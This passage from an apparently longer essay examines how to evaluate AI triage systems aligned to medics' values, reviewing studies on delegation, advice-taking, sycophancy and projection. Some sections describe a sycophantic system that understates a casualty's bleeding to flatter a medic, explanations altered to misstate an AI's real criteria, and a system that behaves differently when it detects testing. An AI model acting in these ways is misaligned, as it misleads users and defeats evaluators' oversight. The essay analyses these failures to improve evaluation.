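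These answers conflict less if evaluators consider one priority at a time. The pluralist case is strong on whether a medic should search or stay, and on how much danger a medic should accept. It is weak on affiliation, at least when affiliation overrides medical need. Using affiliation to choose between two equally urgent casualties is easier to defend, but McVay and colleagues' definition of affiliation focus covers both uses.

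It also matters who bears the consequences. McVay and colleagues suggest a patient advocate as one future use, which would bring a patient's own lifestyle and treatment priorities into medical decisions. The system would then copy the priorities of the person who lives with the result, so matching that person is most of what alignment could mean. In triage, the stranger bears the consequences of the medic's loyalty to her unit, but nobody asks him whom he would let decide.

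Ratings can't show which priorities are acceptable. Suppose 80 of 100 medics favour their own unit and delegate to whichever system does the same. That system will get 80% of the choices. If the army then persuaded all the medics to ignore unit membership, the system would lose its lead even though it hadn't changed.

### Sharing a decision and sharing the reasons

A system can also choose the same patient as a medic, but for reasons she would reject. She might treat a comrade first because his wound is the most urgent, while the system picks him because he belongs to her unit. Park and colleagues call an adviser decision-aligned if it recommends what a person's values favour, and reason-aligned if it argues from values the person holds. Their experiment, which DARPA partly funded, separates these two kinds of alignment.

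Park and colleagues gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their basic values, such as benevolence (care for people close to them), achievement, security and self-direction. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. In one, they had to choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the replies to the party dilemma were roughly as follows.

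| What the adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows your friend that you care |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself |

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. Of their choices, 40% went to the adviser that shared only its reasons, 31% to the one that shared both its reasons and its decision, and 29% to the one that shared only its decision. The first adviser's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the other two was not.

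Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment, dividing $1,000 among charities or screening job candidates. They didn't see what any adviser would say, so they had to rely on their earlier impressions. Preferences shifted towards the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons, by 12.9 percentage points relative to the reasons-only adviser. Among participants who picked an adviser, about 37% chose the one that shared both, 32% the decision-only adviser and 31% the reasons-only adviser. None of the differences between these shares was statistically significant.

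When participants chose which adviser could act for them, the three advisers' shares were within 3 percentage points of one another. The estimates are uncertain by about 12 points either way, so alignment of one kind or the other could still have had a moderate effect. But participants showed no preference close to the medics' 85% preference for the aligned system in the DARPA programme. The medics had just read decisions from the kind of task they were delegating, whereas Park and colleagues' participants had to choose an adviser to handle job applications based on an impression formed in a scenario about a friend's party.

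The type of role made a much bigger difference. Refusals of all three advisers rose from 12% for consulting to 27% for drafting a message for review and 38% for acting. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so a change of task can't explain the difference between them. The drafting question used other situations.

People with clearer priorities were also more likely to refuse some kinds of help. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how strongly they favoured one value over its rival. Refusals to let an adviser draft a message rose from 16% in the group with the weakest priorities to 41% in the group with the strongest, and refusals to consult one rose from 5% to 17%. Refusals to let an adviser act were not significantly related to the strength of people's priorities. A developer can probably match an AI most closely to people with clear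 values, but these people seem, if anything, less inclined to use it.

### Did participants want an adviser to disagree with them?

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an adviser that offers an alternative while arguing from what they care about. That would count against the idea that raters simply reward agreement. But Park and colleagues inferred each "favoured" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do in the dilemmas, and they acknowledge that people's values may not predict their choices. Someone who puts friends before success may still stay home to prepare because she needs to keep her job.

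This is a serious problem because two of the three advisers recommended the favoured decision, so they split the support of everyone who agreed with it. Together they won 60% of the choices. If participants had ignored the reasons, agreed with the favoured decision 60% of the time, and picked at random between the two advisers who recommended it, the shares would have been 30%, 30% and 40%, which is almost exactly what Park and colleagues found. On this reading, participants chose advisers who agreed with them, and the questionnaire misidentified the decision they wanted in 40% of cases. Asking participants for their own decision before they saw the replies would show which reading is right.

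Participants' explanations also suggest that the measured alignment differed from the alignment they experienced. Of the 95 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, 31 said that their preferred adviser matched their own views. Nine of them had picked the adviser that shared both their decision and their reasons, 12 the one that shared only their decision, and 10 the one that shared only their reasons.

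Participants may also have found it hard to tell apart the reasons given by the two advisers that shared their decision, which could explain why they showed no clear preference between these advisers. When Park and colleagues tested the replies on other people beforehand, those people correctly identified the recommended option in 98% of cases and the underlying value in 94%. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5.

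Some participants may also have preferred the reasons-only adviser because it gave them an unselfish argument for the choice that advanced their own interests. For example, they may have liked being told that they could skip the party and still be a good friend. Of the 121 participants, 107 valued concern for others above their own success, so the adviser usually gave them this kind of argument in the four dilemmas that set these values against each other. The preference for this adviser seemed stronger in those four dilemmas than in the rest.

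The experiment also had no adviser that differed from the rater in both decision and reasons. Such an adviser would have made the same recommendation as the reasons-only adviser, but based on the other value. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show whether sharing the rater's reasons makes an unwelcome recommendation more acceptable.

### Advice close to one's own view

People give less weight to advice that is far from what they already think. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) tested this with the usual advice-taking procedure, asking students for the dates of historical events and paying a bonus for accurate final answers. In the first of three studies, the average weight of advice was 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the participants.

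The second study varied how far the advice was from each person's first answer. Yaniv split the 48 participants by how accurate their first answers were.

| Participants | Near advice | Intermediate | Far advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The near advice differed from participants' first answers by about 24 years on average, and the far advice by about 94. The more knowledgeable participants gave far advice half the weight of near advice, while the others showed no clear pattern. However, moving 17% of the way across 94 years is a change of about 16 years, compared with about 8 for the near advice, so far advice still changed people's answers more. A later paper, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, also concludes that the relationship between distance and the use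 of advice is more complex than earlier work assumed.

Discounting advice that is far from one's own estimate can be sensible. The knowledgeable participants' first answers were wrong by 35 years on average, so advice 94 years from their answer was usually worse than their own guess. A skilled medic has similar grounds for doubting a system that keeps disagreeing with her about how badly people are hurt. But this reasoning assumes her judgement is mostly right. If the question is whether she should favour her unit, the system's disagreement with her is no evidence against it.

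In his third study, Yaniv created the advice by adding years to each person's answer or subtracting years from it, so that half of the advice pointed towards the truth. When advice was far from their own answer, the knowledgeable participants gave it a weight of 0.27 if it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 if it pointed away. They could partly tell good advice from bad, but still moved only about a quarter of the way towards advice that would have helped them.

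### Advisers who resemble the person they advise

An adviser's similarity to the person advised also seems to affect how much weight the advice gets. Gino, Shang and Croson (2009) reported in *The impact of information from similar or different advisors on judgment* that people gave more weight to a similar adviser when judging their own actions, and more to a different one when judging other people's. This finding calls for caution because Gino ran two of the three experiments and the co-authors don't currently have the data, according to Croson's statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers.

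A separate experiment supports this. Meng, Chen and Bartels (2015), in *Reasoning About Diverse Evidence in Preference Predictions*, asked 201 people to predict something about an unfamiliar film. Participants could consult three of 12 reviewers, whom the researchers had ranked by how closely their tastes matched the participant's. Of those predicting how much they themselves would like the film, 51% chose the three most similar reviewers, compared with 27% of those predicting what the average person would think and 25% of those predicting box-office takings. In four studies of musical choices, *Receiving advice on matters of taste* found that a similar adviser appealed strongly to people, especially those with more discriminating taste, who preferred one to the majority's opinion.

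These are reasonable strategies. Someone who shares your taste can predict well whether you will enjoy a film, but a mixed group can better predict whether the public will. Triage involves both kinds of question. Which patient is bleeding internally is a question of fact, and a medic would benefit from a second opinion from someone who thinks differently. How to weigh one patient's survival against another's recovery is closer to a question of values. If the medic picks the delegate most like herself, it will share her values but may also share her blind spots.

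People may not notice that they lose accuracy when the opinions they rely on are not independent of each other. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) studied agreement that arises from this dependence. According to Overcoming Bias' *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants estimated the calories in foods such as a bowl of rice, saw three advisers' opinions, and could then revise their estimates for a bonus. Yaniv and colleagues report that participants were more accurate when the opinions were independent, but more confident when the opinions were dependent and agreed.

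Averaging shows why independence matters. Suppose a person and three advisers are equally accurate and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of their four estimates then has half the typical error of a single estimate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only about 4%, because they mostly make the same errors.

A system that developers have tuned to match a medic agrees with her by design. If she checks a decision against the system and it agrees, she has learned little, but she may well feel surer. If she delegates to it because it agrees with her, it carries out her own priorities faster, without the second opinion that might have corrected them.

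### Sycophantic systems

Tuning a system to a person's measured priorities is different from sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, but raters may struggle to tell them apart. Park and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024) and Cheng and colleagues (2026) as evidence that people favour AI responses that agree with their views. Cheng and colleagues report in the title of their *Science* paper that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence" and makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit. If flattery makes people more dependent on a system, it could also make them more willing to delegate to it.

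An evaluator can distinguish a system that shares the medic's priorities from a sycophantic one by checking whether it reports the facts accurately. Suppose the medic tells the system she wants to treat her comrade first. A system that shares her priorities would report that the stranger is bleeding internally and the comrade has a broken leg, and still put the comrade first. A sycophantic system might describe the stranger's bleeding as minor, because that makes her choice look medically sound. It would also recommend treating the comrade first, and the medic might well prefer this system because she would no longer have to admit that she was putting loyalty ahead of need.

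The evaluator could also present the same casualties and vary only the opinion the medic states. A system with stable priorities should give the same answer unless her comments contain new information. If it agrees with every medic who gives her opinion first, it has no priorities for her to share. This kind of sycophancy can't affect ratings in studies where the decision-maker never learns the rater's opinion of the case, but it can once raters talk to the system, as most people who use AI do. Training on raters' approval makes the problem worse, for the same reason it produced more convincing wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

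### Explanations that match the user

A developer can also increase apparent agreement by changing only the explanation. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this on 167 people. From each person's answers to some initial cases, they estimated which criteria that person used. Participants then made a decision, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation of which criteria mattered, and made a final decision. The predictions were always the AI's own. The researchers changed only the explanation, by blending the AI's real criteria with the participant's:

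displayed weight = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × participant's weight

The explanation shows the AI's criteria at α = 0 and the participant's at α = 1. Suppose an AI that predicts people's incomes gives education a weight of 0.6 and working hours 0.4, while the participant gives them 0.2 and 0.8. At α = 0.75, the explanation would show 0.3 for education and 0.7 for hours. It would look sensible to the participant, but it would misdescribe how the AI reached its prediction.

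Participants agreed with the AI significantly more often once α reached 0.75, both when predicting whether someone earned over $50,000 and when predicting whether someone would want a second date. In the dating task, agreement rose even at α = 0.25. When participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, the matched explanations didn't significantly change how often they agreed with the AI, but they raised trust and satisfaction.

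The result for reoffending is a reason to be cautious about relying on trust ratings. Triage is also a high-stakes task, so explanations matched to each medic could make medics rate a system as more trustworthy even though its decisions are identical and they follow it no more often. Trust would then rise with the system's apparent similarity to the medic, which is the pattern that evaluators take as a sign of alignment. The argument that the effects of writing style cancel out across medics with different priorities wouldn't apply here, because a different explanation would persuade each medic.

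After learning about the adjustment, 71.8% of participants rejected it for the high-stakes task and 95.2% said developers should disclose it. Yang and colleagues also found that people were more willing to accept the adjustment in the other tasks, but still broadly expected disclosure. People can evidently object to an explanation that had made them trust the AI more.

Accurate reasons can also change decisions, if people look at them. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation. Two lenders could therefore respond differently to the same recommendation because only one knew the reason for it.

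But many participants avoided finding out. According to Harvard D3, about 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Chan found that people whose bonus depended on repayment sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. This pattern faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. A medic who likes a system's choices may be just as reluctant to learn that it makes them for reasons she couldn't defend. An evaluator who wants to measure reason alignment should therefore show every rater the system's reasons and check that it actually uses them.

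### Expecting an AI to choose as one would oneself

Raters who don't know how a system decides may assume that it decides much as they do. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans in January 2025 to make nine economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger or to risk on a bet. Participants then predicted what a chatbot would choose for a human user facing the same problems, with a bonus for coming close. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

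On average, participants gave the stranger 27 tokens and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. They bet 32 tokens at long odds and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet 12. Across the nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to the AI's. He et al. call this "anthropomorphic projection".

Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally, which He and colleagues call "self-projection". A participant who gave 10 tokens more than another typically made a prediction for the AI that was about 3.5 tokens higher. With choices measured on the appropriate scale for each problem, the figure was between 3.5 and 5 for eight of the problems and about 1.5 for the ninth, a prisoner's dilemma. The AI gave the same answers whoever was predicting, so participants with different expectations couldn't all be right. People who used AI more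 often didn't seem to project any less. A second experiment found that people projected their choices onto other humans to a similar extent.

Participants made their own choices first, so they may have simply repeated those choices when predicting the AI's. To check, He and colleagues included a problem with 200 tokens that participants hadn't faced themselves. People who had been generous with 100 tokens still expected the AI to be more generous with 200. That rules out exact repetition, though someone could have doubled an earlier answer. Using one's own choice as a clue can be reasonable when one knows little about the AI, but it becomes a problem when people delegate on that basis.

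He and colleagues model what happens then. Suppose a woman's ideal choice is 3 units from the average person's, the AI always makes the average choice, and her loss is the square of the difference. If she delegates, her loss is 9. But if she projects her own tastes onto the AI, 40% of the way, she expects it to miss by only 1.8 units, for a loss of 3.24. If the time and effort of deciding herself amount to a loss of 5, she will delegate when she shouldn't. A man in the same position whose ideal is 4 units from the average expects a loss of 5.76 from delegating, so he decides for himself and loses only 5, less than she does.

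A better-aligned AI can leave people worse off. Suppose the loss from a decision is the square of its error, people notice only half of an AI's bias, and deciding for themselves means a loss of 5, as before. If the AI's choices are off by 5 units, people expect a loss of 6.25 from delegating, so they decide for themselves. If developers reduce the error to 4 units, people expect a loss of only 4, so they delegate and actually lose 16. Their greater willingness to delegate would correctly show that the AI had improved, but it would be badly misleading about how well the AI served them.

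In delegation studies, raters usually see some of the system's decisions before they answer, which should reduce projection. But they see only a few, and a medic may assume the rest would follow her own priorities. If a system has treated three casualties as she would have, she may expect it to share her views on children or prisoners, though she has no evidence of how it would treat either.

### Cases that raters don't see

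A few good decisions are only weak evidence that a system rarely makes bad ones. If a system makes an unacceptable choice in 5% of cases, a medic who reads ten decisions has about a 60% chance of seeing none of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If all ten look fine, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, since a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of making ten good decisions in a row. Ruling out rates above 5% by the same standard would take about 60 good decisions in a row.

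These figures assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will face. Triage scenarios for research aren't, because researchers write them to set one priority against another. Two systems may treat the same patients first in every scenario, one because those patients belong to the medic's unit and the other because they are nearest. The systems will choose differently when the nearest patient is from outside the unit, but the test results won't reveal this if none of the scenarios included that situation.

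People make such guesses about each other reasonably well. In a study that He and colleagues describe, Vafa and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict performance on one task from performance on another. Their predictions were good for people but poor for language models. A medic who has worked with many colleagues knows roughly which habits go together in a person. She has no comparable experience with an AI, which may fail in cases that look easy to her.

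In McVay and colleagues' virtual-reality test, people's priorities carried over from one setting to another, but no AI took the test. An AI set to the same scores might behave differently once it had to find the casualties itself. Running the AI through the same virtual emergency would test this, and raters could then judge decisions that nobody had designed to reveal a particular priority.

Even a realistic and varied set of cases wouldn't be enough if a system could tell that it was being tested and behaved differently as a result. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because it hides the system's identity from the medic but doesn't hide the test from the system. Sixty good decisions, or six thousand, would show only how the system acts in tests, and a medic who delegated to it on that evidence would have made no error that a better rater could have avoided. Evaluators would need other kinds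 of evidence, such as records of what the system did in real use, or an examination of how it reaches its decisions that doesn't depend on its own explanations.
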